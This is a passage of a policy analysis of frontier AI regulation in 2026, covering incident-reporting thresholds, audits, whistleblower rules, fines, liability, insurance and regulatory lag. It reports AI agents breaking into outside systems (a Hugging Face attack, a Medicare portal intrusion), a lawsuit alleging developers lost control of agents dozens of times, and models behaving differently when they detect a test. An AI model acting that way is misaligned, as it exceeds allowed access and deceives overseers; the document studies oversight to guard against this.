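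Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading may be too broad, because the exclusion applies only to deception in a test designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking skills. But the other three kinds of reportable incident all require serious harm, and nobody was injured. Mission Local, which published Pho's article, reports that the law also did not cover intrusions by AI systems at Anthropic and Meta.

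A high threshold is partly justified, because software companies deal with many minor security problems and a small office that received a report on each would struggle to find the important ones. But SB 53's threshold is also a result of bargaining. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, writes that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. A law meant to produce early evidence needs to cover near misses, and the threshold excludes most of them.

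On August 22 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal to require monitoring, during training and evaluation, for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise confidential information. Both intrusions fit this description well. A monitoring duty would also address the weeks before a developer discovers an intrusion, which a reporting deadline cannot. But the quoted proposal does not specify whom developers must tell about such conduct, or when. By August 22 OpenAI's security team had known about the Medicare intrusion for at least ten days, and Australia did not hear of it for another nineteen days.

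OpenAI later announced a voluntary schedule for disclosing incidents. An email among the Australian documents cites news reports that the company would disclose incidents within six business days if they were "ready for disclosure" and within twelve if they needed a minor investigation. Six business days is shorter than California's limit of 15 calendar days, but twelve business days is slightly longer, and OpenAI decides when an incident is ready.

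### Requests for information in the EU

The European Commission can request documents and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer complies with the AI Act, without waiting for an incident. It has been able to enforce this power since August 2, 2026. It must state the purpose of a request and set a deadline, and it can fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If the answer is not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the source code.

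In November these powers were only three months old. They are much stronger than California's, but they depend on officials knowing what to ask. Officials who request a developer's safety framework get a document that is already public, but they would learn something new if they asked for every case since January in which an agent entered an outside computer system without permission.

An honest answer could still be incomplete. If the Commission had sent OpenAI that second request on August 3, the answer might well have left out the Medicare intrusion, because the company's review may not yet have found it. A better request would also ask how the developer had searched, which runs it had left out, and when it would finish the search. To write such questions, officials need some experience working inside a developer, or advice from people who have it.

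### What an auditor needs to see

An audit goes beyond a request for information because an outsider examines the evidence directly. How much it finds depends heavily on access:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What this might have revealed about the Medicare intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Send requests to the model and read its replies | That the model could break into a server, but not that it had |
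| The model itself | Inspect its weights, retrain it or remove its safeguards | The same, with more confidence |
| Records | Read logs, test results and incident files | The intrusion, if the auditor knew where to look among billions of runs |
| People and premises | Interview employees and watch work in progress | That the security team had found an intrusion and had not yet told the victim |

In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than a model's answers. The Medicare case supports this view. Even complete access to a model would not show what one copy of it did on a particular day in June. An auditor checking whether a developer follows its own safety framework will often learn more from logs than from the model.

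Each additional level of access also costs more and exposes more secrets. A reasonable law could require records for a yearly check of procedures, and require access to weights only when a model has raised a specific concern.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Auditors with excellent access may still have a reason not to report what they find. In most industries the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who reports too many problems risks losing the client.

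In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested what happens when this changes. The Indian state of Gujarat required industrial plants with high pollution potential to hire outside environmental auditors, and each plant chose and paid its own. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants, randomly assigning 233 to a new system and leaving the other 240 under the old one.

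Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team later visited a random sample of plants unannounced and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system was close to useless. Its auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. In response, the plants cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

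Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so their reports depended on who paid them and who might check their work, not only on their training or conscience. Because the experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, it cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement.

Central payment would be easy to copy for frontier AI. A state could charge each large developer a fee and pay auditors from the fund, without letting the developer negotiate the price. Random assignment would be harder, because Gujarat had many auditors and hundreds of plants, whereas perhaps a handful of organizations can examine a frontier model, and some of them already work for the developers. A regulator could at least choose auditors from an approved list and rotate them.

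Repeating measurements is the hardest part. Another team could measure the smoke from a chimney again in a day, but repeating an eight-week laboratory trial would be slow and expensive. Regulators could still recheck computer-based tests and records. Suppose an audit contains 200 such checks and the auditor has falsified five. If a second team repeats 40 of them, chosen at random, it has about a 68 percent chance of catching at least one falsified check. An auditor who would lose a license after one false result might decide that falsifying results is too risky.

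### Products that recognize a test

An honest and well-paid auditor can still get the wrong answer if the product behaves differently during the test. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that could detect an official emissions test from signs such as speed, duration and steering wheel position. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and reduced them on the road, where some models emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

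The testing laboratories had measured the cars' emissions correctly. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy in emissions by fitting portable equipment to diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after American regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

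AI models, too, can behave differently when they detect a test, even if nobody at the developer intended it. The remedy that worked for cars was to measure them in use. For a frontier model, this means comparing logs of what it did for employees and customers with what it did during testing. Developers would need to keep those logs, and auditors would need permission to see them. Kwon and Casper suggest requiring records of a model's changes, evaluations and incidents for later inspection.

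The Volkswagen case also shows how much a regulator's power to withhold approval can help, since the researchers' findings alone did not produce a confession. No American law currently requires approval before a developer releases a frontier model, so an auditor in the United States who finds a similar discrepancy has no equally strong threat to use.

### The audit arrangements of 2026

Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Whether they work will depend partly on what "independent" means, since Gujarat's old auditors were outsiders too. A yearly audit can show whether a developer followed its safety framework, but it is too infrequent to catch an internal model that the company starts and stops using between audits.

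California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require auditors to enroll with a state agency and would give the public a way to report their misconduct. A registry makes it easier to spot an auditor who approves everybody, and a regulator could eventually use it as the approved list for assigning auditors. But a registry alone still lets developers choose and pay their auditors. It is also useful only if audits take place, and SB 53 doesn't require any.

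The White House Accord lets each company pick its own outside evaluator, as plants did under the system that failed in Gujarat. The signatories have reputations to protect, so they may well choose good evaluators, but the accord would not protect an evaluator whose findings were unwelcome.

Embedded evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised, would work continuously inside a developer. They could see internal models before release, watch how employees use them, and hear about an incident on the day the company discovers it. No other arrangement deals as directly with internal deployment. Kwon and Casper cite the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps its own inspectors at nuclear power plants, as a precedent.

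Unlike nuclear inspectors, who work for the government and cannot be sent home by the plant's owner, embedded evaluators have access only as long as the company allows it. After sharing an office with the company's engineers for years, they may also come to see problems as the engineers do. A law could reduce both risks by letting a public agency choose and rotate the evaluators, guaranteeing their access, and requiring them to report serious findings to the agency as well as to the company. This would put them in much the same position as government inspectors.

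The investigations after the Hugging Face attack suggest that companies sometimes want outside scrutiny. According to Mission Local, outside groups such as METR and Redwood Research contributed much of what the public knows about the recent intrusions, but only because OpenAI chose to give them access. Although OpenAI deserves credit for that choice, the public would have known less if a more secretive developer had been responsible.

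### Employees who speak up

Employees can learn about an internal model or a hidden incident without any legal power to inspect. Kwon and Casper think employees may be the only reliable source on some violations.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If a dismissed employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a high standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

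The whistleblower protection applies only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who notices a problem may not be covered. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to journalists or foreign governments.

An OpenAI employee who wanted to warn Australia in August would have gained little from these provisions. The Medicare intrusion probably involved no catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, and staying silent did not violate the law. California's older whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected violations of other laws to a government agency, and it might have covered a report to American authorities. A broader reporting duty would also help here, because silence about such an intrusion would then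 be a violation that employees could safely report. New York's law has no equivalent protection, according to Kwon and Casper.

### Trade secrets and public knowledge

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information private. Training methods are expensive to develop, and an incident report may describe a software flaw that others could exploit before anyone fixes it. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and sensitive security information from published documents if they explain what kind of information they removed and keep the original for five years. It also exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from the state's public records law.

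Confidentiality should also make developers more candid, since their rivals cannot read what they write. But it leaves the public dependent on officials who may lack the time or skill to notice a problem. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, but Johnson (2025), a reporter at CalMatters, notes that it will be anonymized and will not name the models involved. With so few companies covered, the office may have to remove much of the detail to keep readers from guessing which ones were involved.

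It might be better to publish that an incident happened, along with its date, the company and the type of harm, and keep the technical details confidential until someone has fixed the flaw. Kwon and Casper observe that banking, nuclear and drug regulators already examine commercial secrets without publishing them. This requires secure buildings and trustworthy staff, because a government office that holds details of several leading models would be an attractive target. Governments cannot assume their own systems are secure. Services Australia, for example, did not notice an intruder for almost three months.

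Governments can have their own reasons for secrecy. While Services Australia investigated, its head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the intrusion without mutual agreement. The plan may have been sensible while the portal still had a flaw, but it is a reason not to let the company and the regulator decide between themselves when the public learns of an incident.

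### People who can use the information

OpenAI's email reached Services Australia's inbox for security tips from the public at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, and an employee saw it during a daily check almost 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening, but rated the incident as low impact. Its staff had concentrated on repairing the system and had not yet contacted the AI Safety Institute when a ministerial adviser asked about it on September 19. Nobody seems to have been careless. The agency treated the message as a report of an ordinary software flaw because it had no procedure for one that an AI agent had found and exploited.

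Reporting rules need a known address for reports, someone on duty at night to receive them, and a list of whom to notify next. These cost little compared with hiring the experts needed to assess an internal model. Developers recruit from the same small pool. Dean Ball, who advised the Carnegie report by Ziosi and her co-authors, now works at OpenAI.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) found limited regulatory capacity in Europe too. By early 2025, only three of the 27 EU countries had designated both national authorities that the AI Act requires. This matters less for frontier AI, which the Commission's AI Office supervises directly, than for the many other systems the act covers. In Britain, the AI Security Institute has strong technical staff but no legal power to demand a model, require changes or stop a release. Developers can decline to cooperate, and no one is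 required to tell Parliament if they do.

### Whether better rules can close the gap

Rost doubts that institutions can solve the deepest part of the problem, which is measuring what an AI model can do. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium. AI regulators have no comparable measurements, and Rost concludes that no redesign of regulation will produce them. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one. More disclosure would not help if officials could not understand what they received, or if the model had distorted the evidence during testing.

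Rost acknowledges that the broader study behind this conclusion is modest. He was the only person to rate its six systems of oversight, which range from criminal sentencing software to developers' voluntary commitments. The systems that oversee the most capable AI also tend to have the weakest institutions, so his comparison cannot separate the effect of AI capability from that of weak institutions. But the argument about measurement does not depend on the ratings. Hong and colleagues' trial with novices gives it some support, because even eight weeks of laboratory work left a wide range of possible answers.

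However, much of what a regulator needs to know is easier to establish than a model's abilities. As in a fraud investigation, logs, emails and witnesses can show whether a developer ran a required test, when its security team discovered an intrusion, and whether a filter was on. The Medicare case depended on two dates and a definition, and establishing that 29 days had passed did not require understanding how the model works.

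Officials can also act without fully understanding how a model works. Rost himself observes that they can still order it to shut down, and he rates the U.S. Food and Drug Administration highly for its power to correct or recall medical devices. The agency also lets makers of AI devices specify in advance which changes they may make without a new review. A similar rule could let a developer update an internal model within agreed limits and require an outside examination once the model exceeded them. This would address the gradual changes that Kwon and Casper describe.

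Drug regulators approve medicines without proof that they have no rare side effects. They ask for large trials, monitor patients after approval, and withdraw the drug if people start to fall ill. This works because most harms from medicines appear one patient at a time. A single failure of a frontier model could do much more harm, and there might be no early cases to learn from.

Rost's argument is therefore strongest against rules that depend on judging what a model can do, such as a duty to prove that it is harmless. It is much weaker against duties to keep logs, report intrusions and admit auditors the developer did not choose, because a regulator can check those duties with existing methods even as models become harder to understand.

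## Setting penalties and liability that change behaviour

A regulator who can prove that a developer broke a rule still has to make breaking it a bad bargain. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated offenders as people who compare what they would gain with what they expect to lose. On this view, a penalty deters a breach if

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from the breach.

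In the two-firm game, a firm gains 20 by going fast, so the expected penalty has to exceed 20 to deter it. If the regulator catches one breach in five, the fine has to exceed 100, the value of the whole market. If it catches half of them, a fine above 40 is enough.

Becker pointed out that a state can raise a fine more cheaply than it can hire inspectors, which seems to favor very large fines imposed rarely. But a firm that goes fast against a careful rival wins only 80, so it could not pay a fine of 100 from its winnings. Criminologists have also found that the certainty of being caught generally deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Companies with legal departments are probably more likely than burglars to weigh the size of a penalty against the chance of being caught, as Becker assumed, but their managers can also persuade themselves that nobody will notice.

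### What the legal maximums amount to

The table shows how long a company with $40 billion in annual revenue would take to bring in the amount of the largest fine under each law.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 13 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 13 minutes, then 39 minutes |
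| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as New York | Same as New York |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |

The New York figures come from the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), and the Illinois ones from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In all three states, only the attorney general can seek these penalties.

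Suppose the company would gain $300 million by releasing a model before finishing the required tests, and has a 20 percent chance of being caught. The fine would have to exceed $1.5 billion for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. The EU's maximum of $1.2 billion gives an expected penalty of $240 million, which is slightly too low. It would be enough if the chance of being caught rose above 25 percent. At a 20 percent chance, a single violation of SB 53 gives an expected penalty of $200,000.

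The AI Act's maximum fine for banned practices would be high enough. It is 7 percent of turnover (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 99*), or $2.8 billion for this company. But it does not apply to a developer that neglects its duties to assess and reduce systemic risk.

Legislators in California and New York considered higher fines and then lowered them. SB 53's maximum was once $10 million, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the reduction among the changes made for the bill's opponents. New York's limits fell from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The higher fines would not have changed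 the calculation much, since the company in the example earns $30 million in under seven hours.

### Which year and how many violations

The European Commission's *Article 101* bases the EU's limit on turnover in "the preceding financial year," and for a fast-growing developer the maximum fine depends heavily on which year that is. If revenue rose from $15 billion in 2026 to $40 billion in 2027, the maximum would be $450 million based on 2026 and $1.2 billion based on 2027. In EU competition law, a similar phrase refers to the year before the Commission's decision, not the year before the breach. If the Commission reads the AI Act the same way, a growing company's maximum fine increases while officials investigate.

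The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, interprets the base as the turnover of the whole corporate group. A developer in a group with $400 billion in revenue could then face a fine of up to $12 billion, however little its AI models earn.

A slow decision also weakens the penalty. The Commission has to send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission opened its competition case over Google's shopping service in 2010, fined the company in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024. For a company that discounts future costs by 10 percent a year, a $1.5 billion fine seven years away is equivalent to $770 million today. By then the model that led to the fine would be long obsolete, but the developer might still have the market share it gained from the model.

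In California, the total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. SB 53 penalizes a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited misleading statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own safety framework. But the penalty section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, has no rule for counting violations. If a developer runs a model for 100 days without a safeguard promised in its framework, a court might count one violation or 100. Even 100 violations would cost the developer at most $100 million. If the chance of detection is 20 percent, a court would have to count more than 1,500 violations for the penalty to deter the early release in the example.

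Small fines can add up when there are many violations to count. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication. SB 53 creates far fewer occasions for a violation, because a developer publishes one framework and perhaps a few model reports a year.

Good intentions only partly protect a developer from penalties. The Commission can fine a developer for negligent breaches as well as deliberate ones. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

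### Withdrawal, personal liability and lost contracts

An order to take a model off the market can cost a company much more than a fine. If a company earns half of its $40 billion annual revenue from the model, each day without it costs about $55 million, and after 22 days the lost revenue exceeds the EU's maximum fine. The loss also comes from the product that the breach helped to sell, and is harder to budget for than a fine.

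*Article 93* allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and if the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. A developer that refuses a request to withdraw a model faces a fine with the same 3 percent limit, but it might earn more from a very profitable model than it would pay in fines.

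Regulators hesitate to order a model withdrawn because hospitals, banks and software companies that did nothing wrong would lose a tool they rely on. The evidence is often uncertain too, and a regulator who withdraws a safe model causes visible damage to prevent a harm that nobody can show. American prosecutors learned from the Arthur Andersen case how hard a severe penalty is to undo. A jury convicted the accounting firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people, collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later.

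Governments may also depend on the companies they regulate. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. In budget projections, that money is part of the reason the state's deficit becomes a surplus. A state in this position can still sue, as California did, but developers have reason to doubt it would shut one of them down.

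Personal liability falls on the people who make the decisions. Shareholders pay a company's fine, while the manager who ordered an early release may already have collected a bonus for it. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a chief executive who willfully certifies a false financial report can go to prison for up to 20 years. A similar law could make the head of a developer certify that the company ran the required tests. It would punish lies rather than honest mistakes, but it could deter capable people from taking safety jobs or lead a company to blame a junior employee. The state penalties in the table apply to developers, not to their managers.

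Governments can also stop buying from a company. American federal agencies can bar one from new contracts, usually for up to three years. A three-year bar would cost a developer that sells them $500 million of services a year $1.5 billion in revenue, as much as the fine in the earlier example. But there are so few frontier developers that the agencies might struggle to replace the one they had barred.

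### What authorities have done so far

By early December 2026 no authority appeared to have fined a developer under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Both sets of enforcement powers were less than a year old, and New York's law had not yet taken effect. The Commission was investigating X under a different law, the Digital Services Act, over sexually explicit images made with its Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

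In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including some on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, the state could seek up to $1 million for each violation.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September and sued the company on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack. The suit alleges that OpenAI violated the state's unfair competition law and created a public nuisance (Rijo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*). Neither claim requires the attack to meet SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly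 reported only 27 such incidents. Rijo notes that the complaint describes only some of the 80 as attacks on outsiders, and that no court has yet tested any of these claims.

The suit seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, about five minutes' revenue for the company in the example. The total could be far larger if the court counted a violation for every person who read a misleading safety statement.

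Bonta also wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make it give up any profits from the practices he challenges, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Taking away profits cancels the gain only when the state catches the breach, so it does not fully meet Becker's condition. At a 20 percent chance of detection, a developer would still keep four-fifths of the gain on average. The court-ordered changes may therefore matter more than the money. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. At least eight other states were already suing the company over harm they attribute to ChatGPT.

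Older laws have cost developers more than any frontier AI law has. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 for privacy violations, and the company said it would appeal. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The authors could show whose works were copied and how many, and copyright law sets damages for each work. People harmed by an unsafe model may have neither that kind of evidence nor a statute that sets damages.

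### Making developers pay for harm

Liability payments depend on the damage, whereas fines are limited to an amount legislators chose in advance. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has reason to take every precaution that is worth its cost, including ones no regulator has thought of. Nobody has to write a detailed requirement first, although a court may still have to decide whether the developer was careless.

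The state frontier laws do little to help victims sue. Winshell reports that California's SB 53 lost liability provisions in the legislature. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits over violations of their acts. California's act has no such express bar, but only whistleblowers can sue under it, and only over retaliation. Victims everywhere can still sue for negligence, but they would have to show that the developer's carelessness caused their injury.

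Making developers pay for the harm they cause is difficult when that harm is hard to trace. If someone builds a biological weapon after consulting two chatbots, a downloaded model and a textbook, a court may never learn which of them made the difference. If victims can prove the connection in one case out of five, the developer expects to pay a fifth of the damage. A court would then have to award five times the harm to restore the developer's incentive to prevent it, just as a fine must be five times the gain when one violation in five is caught.

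Another problem is that liability is weakest for the disasters that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets faces a 1 percent chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, and could halve that chance by spending $2 billion. The precaution would save society an expected $2.5 billion, but it would save the developer only $250 million, because bankruptcy limits its loss to $50 billion.

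### When insurance reduces risk

Insurance could make a developer pay for some of that risk every year. If an insurer covers $1 billion in damage and puts the chance of a claim at 2 percent a year, it has to charge at least $20 million a year. If better monitoring of AI agents would halve that chance, the insurer can lower the premium to $10 million, and the developer saves money as long as the monitoring costs less than $10 million a year. The insurer can also inspect the company, require it to pay part of each loss, or refuse to cover it.

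But an insured company has less to lose from an accident and may take less care, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

In the first step of his test, he looks for reasons why companies take too little care without insurance, such as lacking the assets to pay damages, racing for market share, expecting a government rescue or having overconfident founders. The more of these reasons apply, the more an insurer could improve safety. He then asks whether insurers would get companies to take more care, which depends on the risk, the customers and the insurance market. Insurers have sometimes enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, but they have also underpriced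 risks to win customers and encouraged companies to comply superficially or hide information.

Trout sees the most potential for insurance in catastrophic accidents that are not product accidents, because customers already punish careless companies for ordinary product failures by leaving. He does not expect the market to realize this potential by itself, since standard policies typically exclude catastrophes. He recommends requiring the major developers to insure against them, preferably through a single mutual, a specialized insurer that they own together. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer that belongs only to the company it insures.

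A mutual would change the incentives in the two-firm game. If six developers shared losses equally, a $6 billion accident at one of them would cost each of the others $1 billion, so they would have good reason to watch one another. But the careless developer would also pay only $1 billion, so the arrangement would make things worse unless members inspected each other strictly. American nuclear operators already have a similar arrangement. Each has its own insurance, and if one plant's accident exceeds that coverage, all of them contribute to a common fund of about $16 billion.

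The risks that most need insurance are also the hardest to price. Car insurers can learn from millions of accidents. If each of six AI developers had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, an insurer would expect one about every 167 years, and the models would have changed greatly long before it had enough data. The insurer would have to rely on tests and near misses, and would therefore face the same measurement problems as a regulator. Liability insurance also covers only what the developer legally owes, so premiums will not reflect harms that victims cannot trace to a model. And no insurer could pay for a disaster large enough to bankrupt the insurance industry.

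### The case for modest fines

California's small fines are easier to defend for the disclosure duties that make up most of SB 53. Anyone can see whether a developer has published a safety framework, so the chance of detection is close to 100 percent. If writing the framework costs $500,000, a $1 million fine is enough to deter a developer from skipping it. SB 53 applies the same fine to a developer that secretly ignores its framework, and that fine is far too small if the developer could gain $300 million by doing so.

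Modest fines may also encourage developers to report incidents. A report gives the state evidence against the developer, so heavy fines would discourage it. Since the 1970s, American aviation authorities have generally waived penalties for pilots who break a rule unintentionally and report it within ten days. The authorities give up some fines but learn about dangerous mistakes before those mistakes cause a crash.

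Supporters of modest fines can also point to pressure from customers, investors and courts. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), but it asked California to strengthen the law in August, before any authority had fined it. However, reputational pressure depends on what people know. If the complaint's figures are right, more than 50 losses of control had put no public pressure on OpenAI because the public had not heard of them.

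Concern for reputation can even discourage reporting. Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a developer $50 million in lawsuits and lost customers. If it stays silent, it has a 20 percent chance of being found out, losing the same $50 million and paying a fine. Silence then costs less on average unless the fine exceeds $200 million. SB 53's confidential reports lower the cost of disclosure, but its largest fine for failing to report an incident is $1 million. Legislators could keep fines low for breaches that a developer reports promptly and make them many times higher for those it hides.

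## Keeping the rules current as capabilities change

Even a heavy penalty does little good if it enforces a rule written for models that developers no longer build. Regulatory lag builds up as officials notice a change in the technology, agree on a response, pass a law, settle the technical detail and start enforcing it. The EU AI Act has a public date for nearly every one of these stages.

### Where the EU's time went

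The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not define general-purpose AI and dealt only with systems built for specific purposes, according to Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023). OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, and legislators had to fit general-purpose models into a bill that was already well advanced.

| Stage | General-purpose models | High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants |
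|---|---|---|
| Noticing | November 2022 to May 2023, when committees of the European Parliament backed duties for such models | Before April 2021 |
| Agreeing | May to December 2023 | April 2021 to December 2023 |
| Legislating | December 2023 to August 2024, when the act entered into force | The same |
| Settling the detail | August 2024 to July 2025, when the Code of Practice appeared | May 2023 onward, with many standards unfinished in July 2026 |
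| Enforcing | From August 2026 | From December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

For general-purpose models, 44 months passed between ChatGPT's release and the start of enforcement. Legislators reached a political agreement within the first 12 months, so nearly three-quarters of the delay came afterwards. Some of that later delay was deliberate, since developers had a year to get used to their duties before the Commission could fine them.

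Stages can overlap. The Commission requested technical standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, seven months before the political agreement. This head start should have saved time, but the standards became the main official reason for postponing the rules.

### Two explanations for the postponement

A set of amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and for AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Commission proposed the amendments on November 19, 2025, and they entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the original 2026 deadline. The EU took 40 months to make the law and about eight to postpone part of it. The amendments did not change the dates for frontier developers'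 duties.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) identifies late standards and late national authorities as the problem. A company that follows an approved standard can presume that it complies with the act. Without an approved standard, it has to work out for itself what adequate risk management means, and an inspector may disagree.

The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were first supposed to finish their standards for the AI Act by April 2025. That month, Kroet (2025) reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* that the work would probably run into 2026. According to the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national officials, the work was delayed because the standards were complex and the first of their kind, participants from more than 20 countries had to agree on them,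 and many of the experts had never drafted a standard.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC asked a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided to skip the final vote on a standard if its public consultation went well, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reported that some drafters expected this to do serious harm, because standards get their authority from consensus. CEN and CENELEC adopted a standard on quality management on July 12, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*, 2026). The European Commission must still check each standard against the act before companies can rely on it, according to its *General FAQ*.

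The other explanation is pressure over competitiveness. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, traces the proposal to a wider campaign to cut regulation. That campaign drew on a report by Mario Draghi, former head of the European Central Bank, which argued that heavy rules were holding European companies back. Business groups had been pressing the Commission to pause the act, and Mondaq saw the delay as an attempt to keep up with the United States.

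The Commission first proposed that the duties apply six or twelve months after the standards were ready, with the 2027 and 2028 dates only as a limit. The Council and Parliament chose fixed dates instead, as requested by CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but finishing the standards early would no longer make the duties apply sooner.

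The Commission also expected its proposal to save businesses up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of that would come from relaxing a duty to teach staff about AI, a duty that had never depended on a standard. Missing standards explain why the August 2026 date was at risk, but the wish to cut costs better explains the rest of the package. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical, a view consumer groups disputed.

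The same Omnibus shows that the EU can move quickly. In March 2026 the Council added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and the final law applies it from December 2, 2026. The problem was visible, easy to describe and almost impossible to defend. Few frontier risks are as easy to see before they cause harm. Even with this ban, regulators must still judge whether a general image generator has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

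### How far the models moved

The 32 months between the political agreement and enforcement were a long time for the models. If a time horizon doubles at a constant rate,

growth = 2^(months elapsed ÷ months per doubling).

GPT-4, a leading model when legislators reached their agreement, had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes. The table shows how long that horizon would be after 32 months of growth.

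| Doubling time | Growth over 32 months | 3.5 minutes becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 24 times | 1.4 hours |
| 4 months | 256 times | 15 hours |
| 89 days | almost 2,000 times | 115 hours |

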